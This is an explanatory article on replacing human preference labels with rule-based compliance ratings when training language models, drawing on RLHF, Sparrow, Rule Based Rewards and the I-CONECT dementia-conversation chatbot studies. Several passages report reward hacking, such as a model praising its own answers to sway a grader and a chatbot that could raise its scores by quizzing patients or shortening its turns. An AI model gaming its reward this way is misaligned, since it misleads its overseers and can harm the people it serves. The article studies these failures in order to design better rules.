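# Training a language model on rule-based compliance ratings instead of human preference labels

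## What changes when rules replace human preference labels

A language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. That alone does not make it a good assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model with only this training may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind of answer they chose more likely.

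Training on rule-based compliance ratings keeps most of that process but changes where the judgements come from. Developers start with a protocol, a written description of how the model should behave in some task, such as a guide to clinical conversations. They turn each item into a rating rule, a fixed procedure that scores a response or a conversation, either with code or by putting a question to another model. The compliance rating is one of these scores or a combination of several, and the model is trained to raise it.

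### The usual pipeline

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers so that it would at least respond to instructions. The feedback stage then had three steps.

First, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair has a preference label, a person's judgement that one of the two answers is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats replacing absolute scores with comparisons as the central step of the method. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score answers consistently over time.

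Labels cover only the answers that somebody read, and training needs a score for answers that nobody has read yet. So the second step trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that returns one number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, ties this number to the labels:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

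The left side is the probability that a labeller picks response A over response B to the same prompt. The rewards of the two responses are $r_A$ and $r_B$, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

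Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the labellers made. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. The result is only a fair imitation of a labeller. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labellers they had not learned from 69.6% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

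In the third step the language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximises is the reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy's response, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces that response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The developers choose $\beta$, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. A response that training has made ten times as likely gets a penalty of $2.3\beta$,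 while one whose probability hasn't changed gets none. Averaged over the policy's responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, hence the name KL penalty.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw during training, where its scores are more reliable. Without such a penalty, training tends to lead to overoptimisation, where higher scores no longer bring better answers.

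### What the swap touches, and what it leaves alone

Rules replace the human labellers in the first step, and the later steps can stay the same. One option is to use the rules to produce the preference pairs. In the RLHF Book (2026), Nathan Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer asks a model for the poem once with the constraint and once without it, then labels the first poem "chosen" and the second "rejected". The pair can train a reward model just as a human-labelled pair would, without anyone having to judge the poems.

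The other option drops the reward model and uses the rating directly in reinforcement learning. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) did this with lists of weighted criteria, which much of the recent literature calls rubrics. The training objective still included a KL penalty.

Replacing human preference labels with compliance ratings changes what the reward means. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. A compliance rating fits the model to something narrower, the words of a protocol as some procedure measures them. The rating is a proxy for the behaviour the protocol is meant to produce. The KL penalty also takes on a slightly different job. A word counter, unlike a reward model, counts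 correctly however odd the text becomes. But people chose the count because it went along with good behaviour in ordinary text, and that link can break in unusual text.

Ratings come from three quite different places, and a good deal depends on which.

A program can check some rules by counting, such as what share of the words in a conversation the user speaks, or how many of the model's words fall outside a given vocabulary list. It returns the same number every time and costs almost nothing to run. In mathematics training, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward is often the sum of two checks, one for the required format and one for whether the final answer matches the known solution. The same paper notes that these checks are hard to write when an answer can take many correct forms, as a proof can.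 They are even harder to write for conversation, because code can count the questions a model asks a patient but cannot tell whether a question is tactful or blunt.

In early work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues found that a score based on counting can become less reliable as the model improves. They tested ROUGE, a long-established metric that measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference written by a person. ROUGE agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their better, feedback-trained model.

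A second language model can grade whether a response follows a rule. This grader reads the text together with a question such as "Does the response contain a short apology?" and answers yes or no, or gives a mark. It can check rules that code cannot, but it also has its own weaknesses, which become part of the reward.

**Logged user behaviour** includes, in Lambert's list, the time spent on a page, closing a tab, and repeating a question to the model. Unlike a thumbs-up button, it doesn't require asking users for a rating. Search engines have learned from clicks for decades, and *WildReward* (2026) applies the approach to reward models, learning them from people's everyday interactions. However, a log shows what someone did but not why, so the reason has to be guessed. For example, a user may stay for an hour because the conversation is helpful or because they still don't have an answer.

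Code and graders can rate a response as soon as the policy writes it. Logs exist only for conversations that real users have had, so developers who want to train on them usually need a reward model that predicts what a user would do next, or another language model to play the user. Some measures also belong to more than one category. For example, code can calculate the user's share of the words in a conversation, but the result depends partly on how the user behaves.

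### Sparrow, and the removal of the human judge

Sparrow, a question-answering dialogue agent built at DeepMind, was an intermediate step between preference labels and automatic ratings. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke "helpful, correct and harmless" down into 23 short rules, including "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". Each rule had to make sense by itself because a rater would see only one at a time. The rater tried to talk the model into breaking that rule, then reported whether it had.

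The team trained a rule model on these reports. It takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and returns the probability that the agent broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all the rules. The team also trained a separate reward model on ordinary preference labels. In reinforcement learning, the agent's reward was the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, plus small rewards computed by code for valid and concise answers, with a KL penalty. The finished system also used the two models to pick the best of eight candidate answers. It broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

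One of the team's comparisons shows why they used rules. Training on preference labels alone made people like the agent's answers much more, but it also made the agent break the rules more often. Raters were not rewarding compliance when they picked the better answer. The team suspected that many of them had never done the rule-rating task and chose rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

Before Sparrow, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined a reward model with a KL penalty for language models, and the summarisation and InstructGPT projects scaled this up with more and more human comparisons. Sparrow kept the human judges but gave them written rules. In the same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model compare responses and produce preference labels from broad written principles, along the lines of "choose the response that is less harmful".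 According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a 2023 comparison found the results about as good as those from human labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, returned to narrow rules and had a grader apply them during training. They used 518 hand-labelled responses to tune the grader's prompts, whereas Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

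### Why developers want the swap

The obvious reason to replace human preference labels is their cost. Labelling the training data for the summarisation project took thousands of hours. Lambert estimates that doing this well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and calls a contract of about $500,000 small. Such a contract might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data wasted. Teams often have to book labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

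Mu and colleagues point out that human preference labels become outdated when the guidelines change, and that vague instructions leave annotators to fall back on their own assumptions. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured answers to people at risk of self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to somebody in another country. With rules, developers can fix such a problem by editing a sentence and running the ratings again instead of paying for new labels.

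Specific rules also make judgements more consistent, even when people are still the judges. Glaese and colleagues had two raters assess each dialogue against specific harm rules and against one general rule about harmful statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one. Neither figure is high, so even a specific written rule leaves room for disagreement about what it means. Specific rules also helped classifiers. The team trained two on the same dialogues to predict whether the agent had broken any rule. The one that worked rule by rule scored 0.85 on AUC, and the one that judged safety in general scored 0.77. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

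People can also read a rule and argue about it. As Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a single preference score offers little insight into why a model did well or badly. With separate ratings for each rule, a clinician can see that the model opened the session properly and then talked too much.

Using an automated grader also spares people some unpleasant labelling work. Sparrow showed no improvement on its rules about insults, stereotypes and microaggressions. One explanation the team offers is that they collected less data on those rules to protect their raters' well-being.

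### What goes missing

A human rater can object to something that nobody thought to put in the instructions, which a rating rule cannot do. The best measurement of this gap again comes from Sparrow, where the team also asked raters to draw out anything harmful. At least 19 of 566 such dialogues, about one in thirty, turned up harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the raters were trying to cause trouble and the rules were not meant to be complete. Still, the rules missed these harms even though the team had consulted the literature on harms and a legal expert before writing the rules.

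Rules can miss ordinary differences in quality between answers. Rezaei and colleagues describe a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. One answer mentions it and usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another mentions it and adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility. Both get full marks, though a person comparing them would probably see the difference at once.

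Such gaps matter more in reinforcement learning, because the policy changes during training and may develop habits the rules don't cover. Rezaei and colleagues cite a model that began praising its own answers with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the grader to mark the advice as relevant. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives", however finely they are divided.

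Rezaei and colleagues' remedy is to bring back comparisons between answers. During training, a language model compares pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and writes new criteria for differences that the existing list misses. This gave improvements of up to 8% over a fixed list. It is a decent substitute for an attentive human rater, though the model writing the criteria can miss the same problems as the grader.

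Human raters also miss some problems. Sparrow's training raised its measured bias on ambiguous questions about social groups from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is even-handed and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. That kind of pattern shows up only across many conversations, so a person reading just one would miss it, and a rule applied to just one would not detect it either. Still, Lambert reports that the leading laboratories continue to treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though AI-generated preference labels perform comparably in academic work.

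## Writing a protocol as rules that a program can score

Sparrow's rules were short prohibitions that a rater could check one at a time. A clinical protocol is harder to turn into ratings because it describes how a whole session should go, and its writers expect trained people to fill in the gaps. For example, researchers tested the I-CONECT trial's protocol on real people, then wrote it into a chatbot's instructions and scored the chatbot's conversations automatically. Each step lost or altered part of the protocol.

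### The trial

*The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) in Socially Isolated Adults* (Yu, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of a trial that tested whether regular conversation helps protect the thinking of socially isolated people aged 75 and over. Participants had either normal cognition or mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that often comes before dementia. People counted as isolated if they had a small social network, had at most two conversations a week that lasted half an hour or longer, or often felt lonely.

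One group had 30-minute video chats with trained interviewers four times a week for six months, then twice a week for another six. A control group had no video chats. Both groups got a ten-minute phone call every week, so that the control group had some contact with staff too. The people who tested participants' cognition did not know who was in which group.

The team planned for 320 participants, but the pandemic interrupted the trial and left it with 186. After six months, the video-chat group scored 1.75 points higher than the control group on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test of general cognition. The p-value was 0.03, which means a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the chats did nothing. Participants with normal cognition also scored 2.56 points higher on a word-naming test. At the end of the year, those with MCI scored 2.19 points higher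 on recalling a short story they had just heard. Emotional well-being improved in both groups. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Trials Reveal that Internet-Based Conversations Help Sustain Brain Function in Older Adults* (2024) suggests that a short weekly call may be enough to lift mood, while better cognition takes frequent conversation.

This is decent evidence, though the trial was fairly small. *Who Benefited Most from the Internet-Based Conversational Engagement RCT (I-CONECT)?* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had complete six-month data for only 139 of the 186 participants. For more than half of them, the team had to estimate at least one full test score from a telephone version of the test.

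The bigger problem for anyone writing rating rules is that the trial tested all its features together. The benefit might have come from interviewers who let participants do most of the talking, from the daily themes and pictures, or simply from two hours of company a week. It might also have come from meeting new people. *The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Trial (I-CONECT)* (Dodge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each participant's interviewer changed every week so that participants would meet new people. Anyone who scores one of these features is therefore assuming that it matters.

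### The chatbot and its scores

Trained interviewers are expensive, so Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A-CONECT*, used ChatGPT as the interviewer. They estimated that 16 half-hour sessions would cost about $44, compared with $192 for a human. Their prompt told the model to ask the user's name, offer three topics with pictures, and then keep its turns short, encourage the user to talk, and bring up old memories. If the user lost track, the model was to allow a pause and help them put their memories in order.

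The team tested the chatbot on simulated users, which they call digital twins. Each twin was a copy of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, fine-tuned on ten conversations from one trial participant with MCI. Nine twins each had 20 conversations with the chatbot, and the team compared these with conversations between the twins and ChatGPT given no instructions. A conversation ended when one side said goodbye or it reached 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words).

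Four of the scores matter most here. The first two depend on GPT-4, which acted as the grader and judged one turn at a time, a turn being everything a speaker says before the other replies:

$$\text{recall ratio} = \frac{\text{turns in which the patient talks about a past experience}}{\text{turns in the conversation}}$$

$$\text{fluency ratio} = \frac{\text{fluent turns by the patient}}{\text{all turns by the patient}}$$

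Code can compute the other two by counting:

$$\text{word ratio} = \frac{\text{words by the patient}}{\text{words by the interviewer}}$$

$$\text{question ratio} = \frac{\text{interviewer turns that contain a question mark}}{\text{all turns by the interviewer}}$$

| Score | ChatGPT without instructions | A-CONECT chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall ratio | 0.271 | 0.423 | 0.001 |
| Patient fluency ratio | 0.462 | 0.421 | 0.212 |
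| Word ratio | 0.425 | 0.701 | 0.014 |
| Question ratio | 0.213 | 0.616 | below 0.001 |

Three scores rose clearly, and patient fluency did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues used the scores to compare prompts, not as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the results come from models that had not been trained to raise the scores.

The question ratio above corrects the paper's formula, which divides by the interviewer's words instead of turns. With that formula, a score of 0.616 would mean one question turn for every 1.6 words, which no normal conversation could produce. The paper also describes the measure as the ratio of questions in the conversation, which fits a count of turns. The denominator must be the interviewer's turns alone, because two speakers who alternate each have about half the turns, so one speaker's questions could not make up 61.6% of the total.

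An error like this does little harm in a results table, but it could matter a lot in a training script. Dividing the number of questions by the number of words would reward the model for short turns as well as for questions. A chatbot that answered everything with "And then?" would score 0.5, far higher than a sensible interviewer would.

The recall ratio is similarly ambiguous. Hong and colleagues specify that patient fluency uses only the patient's turns, but for recall they write just "turns in the conversation". The share of the patient's turns that recalled an experience is 42% if this phrase means only the patient's turns, and about 85% if it means everyone's.

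### What each score stands for

The **word ratio** is the measure taken most directly from the trial. According to Yu and colleagues, the interviewer should speak no more than 30% of the words, which means a ratio of patient to interviewer words of at least 2.33. The chatbot scored 0.701, so it produced 59% of the words and the patient 41%. With ChatGPT without instructions, the patient's share was 30%. The prompt therefore helped, but the chatbot still talked about twice as much as the protocol allows. Scoring the ratio only as "higher is better" hides the fact that both versions would have failed a pass mark of 2.33.

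The ratio can also rise without the patient saying any more, because it doubles if the chatbot halves its own words. It also doesn't depend on what anyone says, so a chatbot can score well even when few of its turns are fluent. In one of the paper's experiments, the team fine-tuned a version of the chatbot on transcripts of the human interviewers and tested it on one twin. This version had the best word ratio of the four they tried, 0.762 against 0.580 for the chatbot with the prompt alone. But GPT-4 judged only 14% of its turns fluent, and the twin's own fluency fell from 0.656 to 0.146.

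The score also depends on the user. *The Feasibility of Connecting Conversations* describes a protocol for interviews about nursing-home care in which the person answering should speak at least half the words. Interviews with care staff met this rule 98% of the time and interviews with relatives 97%, but interviews with residents met it only 64% of the time. The residents may have had less to say or found it harder to speak. With a fixed pass mark, an interviewer would score worse for talking to quieter people.

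The **question ratio** is meant to measure the interviewer's effort to draw the user out. It counts "What was your wedding like?" and "Nice, isn't it?" equally, whether or not the user answers. The experiment with a single twin again gives a counterexample. When the team removed the behaviour guidelines from the prompt, the chatbot still asked far more questions than plain ChatGPT, with a ratio of 0.643 against 0.293. Yet the twin recalled slightly less (0.107 against 0.130) and spoke a smaller share of the words. Hong and colleagues suggest that more questions may reduce how much the patient speaks.

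Some questions may be harmful. Cognitive Stimulation Therapy, an established group programme for people with dementia, discourages quizzing people on what they remember. A model trained to raise the question ratio could do so by quizzing them.

The I-CONECT transcripts came without punctuation, and the team added it with software, so a count of question marks partly measures how the software punctuates speech.

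The **recall ratio** is a proxy for exercising the memory, which is meant to protect cognition. Simulation is a serious weakness here because a digital twin has no past to remember. When GPT-3.5 produces a story about a family cookout, it is generating text in the style of an old person's reminiscence. The score shows that the chatbot's prompts lead to more text of that kind, but not whether they would make a real person search their memory. With real users, the ratio could rise because someone tells the same story five times or makes one up to satisfy the chatbot.

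The score is also a poor match for the instruction it is meant to test. Hong and colleagues present it as a check on whether the chatbot helps users who cannot speak logically to sort out their memories. But a user who talks happily and coherently about the past would raise the score even if the chatbot gave no such help.

The **fluency ratio** is a proxy for how much the chatbot helps someone put thoughts into words. The chatbot could probably raise it most easily by asking yes-or-no questions, since short answers are rarely garbled. The ratio also conflicts with the purpose of the twins, which is to resemble real patients. The team checked this resemblance by comparing seven features of their language, such as word length, with those of the patients. If a twin became much more fluent, the chatbot might be helping, or the twin might just have stopped resembling its patient.

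Better twins would help with part of this. Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge (2026), in *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance*, built new ones for five I-CONECT participants and used a classifier to identify which participant a response came from. In one comparison, it was right 49% of the time for real responses, 44% for the twins' responses, and 20% for an ordinary GPT model's, which is about chance. So the twins sound a good deal like particular people. A test of chatbots also depends on whether the twins would react as those people do to an interviewer who behaves differently, and these results don't show that.

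None of the four scores covers the weekly change of interviewer. A chatbot can introduce new topics, but it is hard to see how it could replace meeting new people. In its 2024 announcement, Massachusetts General Hospital quoted the trial's leader, Hiroko Dodge, as saying that chatbots might work as well as humans for cognitive stimulation, and said this was still being investigated.

Later work on the chatbot kept the word ratio as the main measure. In *AI-CONECT*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) generated and evaluated prompts automatically instead of writing them by hand. The user's word ratio rose from 0.235 with ChatGPT to 0.489 with the new prompts (p = 0.0004), again with simulated users only. The abstract doesn't define the ratio, so these figures can't safely be compared with the earlier 0.701. The user did almost half the talking if 0.489 is the user's share of all words, or about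 a third if it is the user's words divided by the chatbot's. Both are well below the trial's 70%.

### How much of a score can be grader error

Two of the scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, which Hong and colleagues checked by labelling 100 turns by hand for each task. GPT-4 agreed with their labels on 82% of the turns for fluency but only 63% for recall.

An accuracy of 63% is worse than it sounds, because tossing a coin would give 50%. If 37 of the 100 turns contained a recalled experience, a program that always answered "no" would also score 63%. The paper gives only the overall accuracy, so we can't tell how GPT-4 compares with such a program. With a sample of only 100 turns, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 72%.

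If the recall ratio uses the patient's turns and GPT-4 mislabels 37% of them, the measured ratio could be off by as much as 0.37 in either direction. The true ratio would be lower by that amount if every mistake were a false alarm, and higher if every mistake were a miss. The true value could therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.79 for the chatbot, which scored 0.423, and from 0 to 0.64 for ChatGPT, which scored 0.271. The improvement of 0.152 is less than half the possible error in either score. For fluency the margin is 0.18, so the true value for a score of 0.421 could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.60.

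These are worst cases. In practice, false alarms and misses partly cancel out. A grader that makes the same mistakes about both chatbots can also still rank them correctly. Random mistakes tend to make a real difference look smaller, so the true improvement in recall could well be larger than measured.

Mistakes are a problem when they favour one side. Suppose GPT-4 tended to count "Yes, I remember that" as recalling an experience. A chatbot that kept asking "Do you remember?" would then score higher than it should. The p-value of 0.001 doesn't rule this out, because the test assumes GPT-4's labels are correct and only checks whether the difference could be due to chance. Training makes this kind of mistake more dangerous, because it also makes replies that score well by mistake more common.

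### Newer ways of scoring a protocol

One response to vague rules is to break conversation into named moves. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ChatWise*, have one model choose one or two moves from a list, such as asking an open question or acknowledging what the user said, and a second model write the reply. They drew the list from earlier research on conversations, including those in I-CONECT. This made it possible to compare the chatbot with the trial's human interviewers. The team took 150 real conversations, had GPT-4o label the moves the interviewer made at each turn, and checked whether the chatbot would have made the same ones:

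$$\text{match} = \frac{\text{chatbot's moves that the interviewer also made}}{\text{all moves the interviewer made}}$$

ChatWise scored close to 1 throughout, well above a chatbot that wrote its replies without choosing moves first. This measure is better than counting question marks because it compares the chatbot with people who knew the protocol and were responding to the same situation. But the formula doesn't penalize extra moves. If the interviewer only asked an open question and the chatbot planned both an acknowledgement and an open question, the chatbot still gets full marks. The comparison between the two chatbots was also uneven. The team scored ChatWise on the moves it planned, but scored the other chatbot on moves that GPT-4o inferred from its finished replies. ChatWise could therefore get a high score for its plan and still write a clumsy reply.

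Yang and colleagues then ran ChatWise with the nine digital twins from A-CONECT. The ratio of the user's words to the chatbot's rose from 0.74 to 0.86 when GPT-4o chose the moves. They also had GPT-4o judge in which of two conversations the user listened better, spoke more fluently and made more sense. Because such judges often favour whichever text comes first, they ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and threw out the 19% of pairs where the answer changed. ChatWise won 50% of the remaining comparisons on listening, 47% on fluency and 48% on making sense, so the judgments showed no improvement. With a different model choosing the moves, ChatWise won slightly more than half of the comparisons on fluency and making sense. This is the clearest sign in the I-CONECT work that the user's share of the talking and the quality of the conversation are separate things.

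Other teams rely on graders for nearly everything. In *Think Before You Comfort*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Cantonese-speaking facilitator for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy groups. It plans each reply around 18 principles of the therapy, writes four candidates and sends the one that scores best for safety, strategy and empathy. Like the A-CONECT scores, these ratings are used to choose among outputs and don't change the model's weights. The team avoided reinforcement learning partly because they thought it was prone to reward hacking in such a sensitive setting.

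Two language models judged the results, and the correlation between their scores averaged 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was lowest, at 0.27, for adherence to the therapy's principles, which is the closest measure in the study to a compliance rating. The choice of judge could change the conclusion. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, one judge scored the new method 0.77 points above ordinary step-by-step prompting on adherence, and the other scored it 0.05 points below. Ten older people and their caregivers also rated the responses and favoured the new method on safety and empathy.

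Another of their scores failed in a different way, because it never varied. Both judges gave all six models 10 out of 10 for avoiding harmful responses, under every way of prompting them. A constant score is useless as a reward because training can't use it to favor one response over another. In the team's separate stress test, the system with ordinary prompting safely handled none of the five messages suggesting self-harm or suicide. That test was stricter, since a reply had to take a suitable next step as well as avoid doing harm. Rare emergencies also need their own test cases and their own rule.

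### Writing the rules and testing them

The first step is to split the protocol into items that somebody could observe in a transcript. "Be patient" is too vague to score, but "does not ask again when the user is still answering" is specific enough. Items often need splitting further than expected. In one of Jiang and colleagues' test cases, an agitated man with dementia wants to go home to his mother, who is dead. GPT-4o told him that she wouldn't be waiting, which the therapy advises against. Another model told him that she was probably having a nap. The second reply would pass a rule against contradicting a delusion, so the protocol also needs a rule against playing along.

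It helps to write items about what the chatbot does, because the chatbot controls that. Three of the four A-CONECT scores depend wholly or partly on what the patient does, so they also vary with the patient's mood, health and talkativeness. Here is how some of the I-CONECT protocol might look as rating rules:

| Protocol item | Rating rule | Scored by | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the participant do most of the talking | The chatbot's words are at most 30% of the total | Code | Session |
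| Let the participant choose the topic | The chatbot offers three topics and stays with the one chosen | Grader | Session |
| Draw out memories | The chatbot invites a story about the past without testing the user's memory | Grader | Turn |
| Help a user who loses the thread | After a muddled turn, the chatbot gives the user time or helps to order the story | Grader | Two turns |

Code is the better choice for anything it can count, including talk share, reading-level formulas and vocabulary lists. Other items can be rewritten until code can handle them, as happened when drawing people out became a count of question marks. If the countable version loses the point of the item, a grader is the better choice despite its mistakes.

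The unit over which a rule is scored needs as much care as its wording. A limit on talk share makes sense over a session but not over a turn, because a chatbot may need a long turn to explain the pictures. A rule about helping a confused user applies only after a confused turn, so the score should leave out sessions without one. How the scores are combined also affects the result. The nursing-home interviewers in *The Feasibility of Connecting Conversations* asked 88% of their required questions on average, which is good by that study's standard, but they asked all six in only 63% of conversations.

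Before any training, at least two people who know the protocol should rate the same sample of conversations without seeing the automatic scores. If they can't agree on whether a reply helped a confused user, the rule needs rewriting, and changing the grader won't fix it. If they agree with each other nine times out of ten but the grader agrees with them only six, the problem is the grader or its instructions.

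The comparison should count false alarms and misses separately and cover enough turns. A measured accuracy of 63% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way with 100 labelled turns, and by about five with 400. The sample also needs enough examples of rare items, because otherwise a grader that always answers "no" will appear highly accurate.

Rules scored by code need this check too. Even if a program counts words correctly, the experts can still judge whether the sessions with the best word ratios were the better sessions. The sample should include some deliberately bad conversations, such as ones where the chatbot only grunts, asks one question after another, or talks nonsense. A-CONECT's fine-tuned chatbot would have exposed the weakness of the word-ratio rule at once, because it had a high word ratio but garbled speech. The sample should also include text from several models,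 because a rule that passes on today's chatbot may become less reliable once training has changed the chatbot, as ROUGE did in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries.

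## Turning the ratings into a reward

A compliance rating can serve as the reward directly, or a reward model can learn to predict it from a stock of rated conversations.

Running the rules directly is a better default than training a reward model to predict the ratings. A reward model adds its own prediction errors to any errors in the ratings, and training can exploit both. A few lines of code can calculate a word ratio exactly, so there is no need to predict it with a neural network.

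Developers need a reward model when the rating can't arrive in time, such as when it depends on what real users do next. Meta's model of how users react to a chatbot, discussed under engagement, is one example.

Some other ratings are slow to produce. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a language model with 72 billion parameters to grade responses to 130,000 instructions, one requirement at a time. With 25 scores averaged for every requirement, the grading took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, while training a model on the results took about three hours. Averaging only five scores cut the grading to 40 hours and reduced performance only slightly on two of three benchmarks, but the gains on the third became less consistent.

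A common compromise is to use a smaller grader. In *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026), a judge with 235 billion parameters helped prepare the training data, but a model with 7 billion checked the answers during reinforcement learning. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) describes reward models of about the same size that learned to predict the scores much larger models would give, so the larger models didn't have to run during training.

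A language model can also write the grader as code. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes committees of small programs that a language model wrote from rubrics. The committees were 89% accurate on one test set and 68% on another, so this kind of grading suits some judgements much better than others.

### Computing the rules during training

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) shows how to apply rules during training when checking them requires a grader. Mu and colleagues wanted a chatbot that refused dangerous requests politely and answered everything else. Their written policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under it, the model should answer some requests, refuse others with a brief apology, and respond with more empathy to people who wanted to harm themselves.

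The researchers gave human annotators the whole policy and asked them to rate responses from 1 to 7. They found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions, so for the model grader they split the policy into propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology, another that it criticises the user's request or values, and another that it complies with at least part of the request.

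Rules then rank the combinations. When the model should refuse, the best response refuses, doesn't judge the user and doesn't comply. A refusal that judges the user ranks lower, and a response that complies ranks lowest. When the model should answer, refusing counts as a fault.

The grader reads the conversation, the response and one proposition, and answers yes or no. The reward uses the probability of "yes" instead of the answer, so a half-hearted apology might count as 0.6. The team used a grader trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at spotting disallowed content. The largest grader, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 94% of the propositions correctly on hand-labelled examples, compared with 75% for the second largest and 44% for the smallest, which was worse than chance.

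The total reward is a sum:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{existing}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

$R_{\text{existing}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human preference labels about helpfulness, and its training data contained no unsafe requests. Each $\phi_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 from the grader, and each $w_i$ is its weight. Most of the $\phi_i$ are probabilities for single propositions, and five combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". There are 18 to 23 $\phi_i$, depending on how the model should respond.

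To set the weights, the team needed responses with a known ranking. A language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. If the right answer was a refusal, it wrote one good refusal, two with deliberate flaws and one that contained the disallowed content. No annotator had to rank them, because the team had chosen the flaws. The weights then minimise a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is:

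$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right)$$

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the existing reward model gives 2.0 to a refusal with a lecture and 1.5 to a clean refusal. With the rule weights at zero, the loss is 1.5. Fitting raises the weights until the rules add 1.5 more to the clean refusal's score than to the other's, which puts the clean refusal ahead by 1. If the reward model had already scored the clean refusal 3 points higher, this pair wouldn't have changed the weights.

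Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response are enough. The team could also test the reward before any reinforcement learning by counting how often it ranked a flawed response above the ideal one on prompts held out from fitting.

The size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. In one experiment the team set them by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content. After training, only 2.9% of the model's refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying every weight by ten raised this to 67.5%, and using fitted weights instead gave 76.7%. The original weights were presumably too small to offset the existing reward model's scores.

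For the main comparison, members of the team labelled responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

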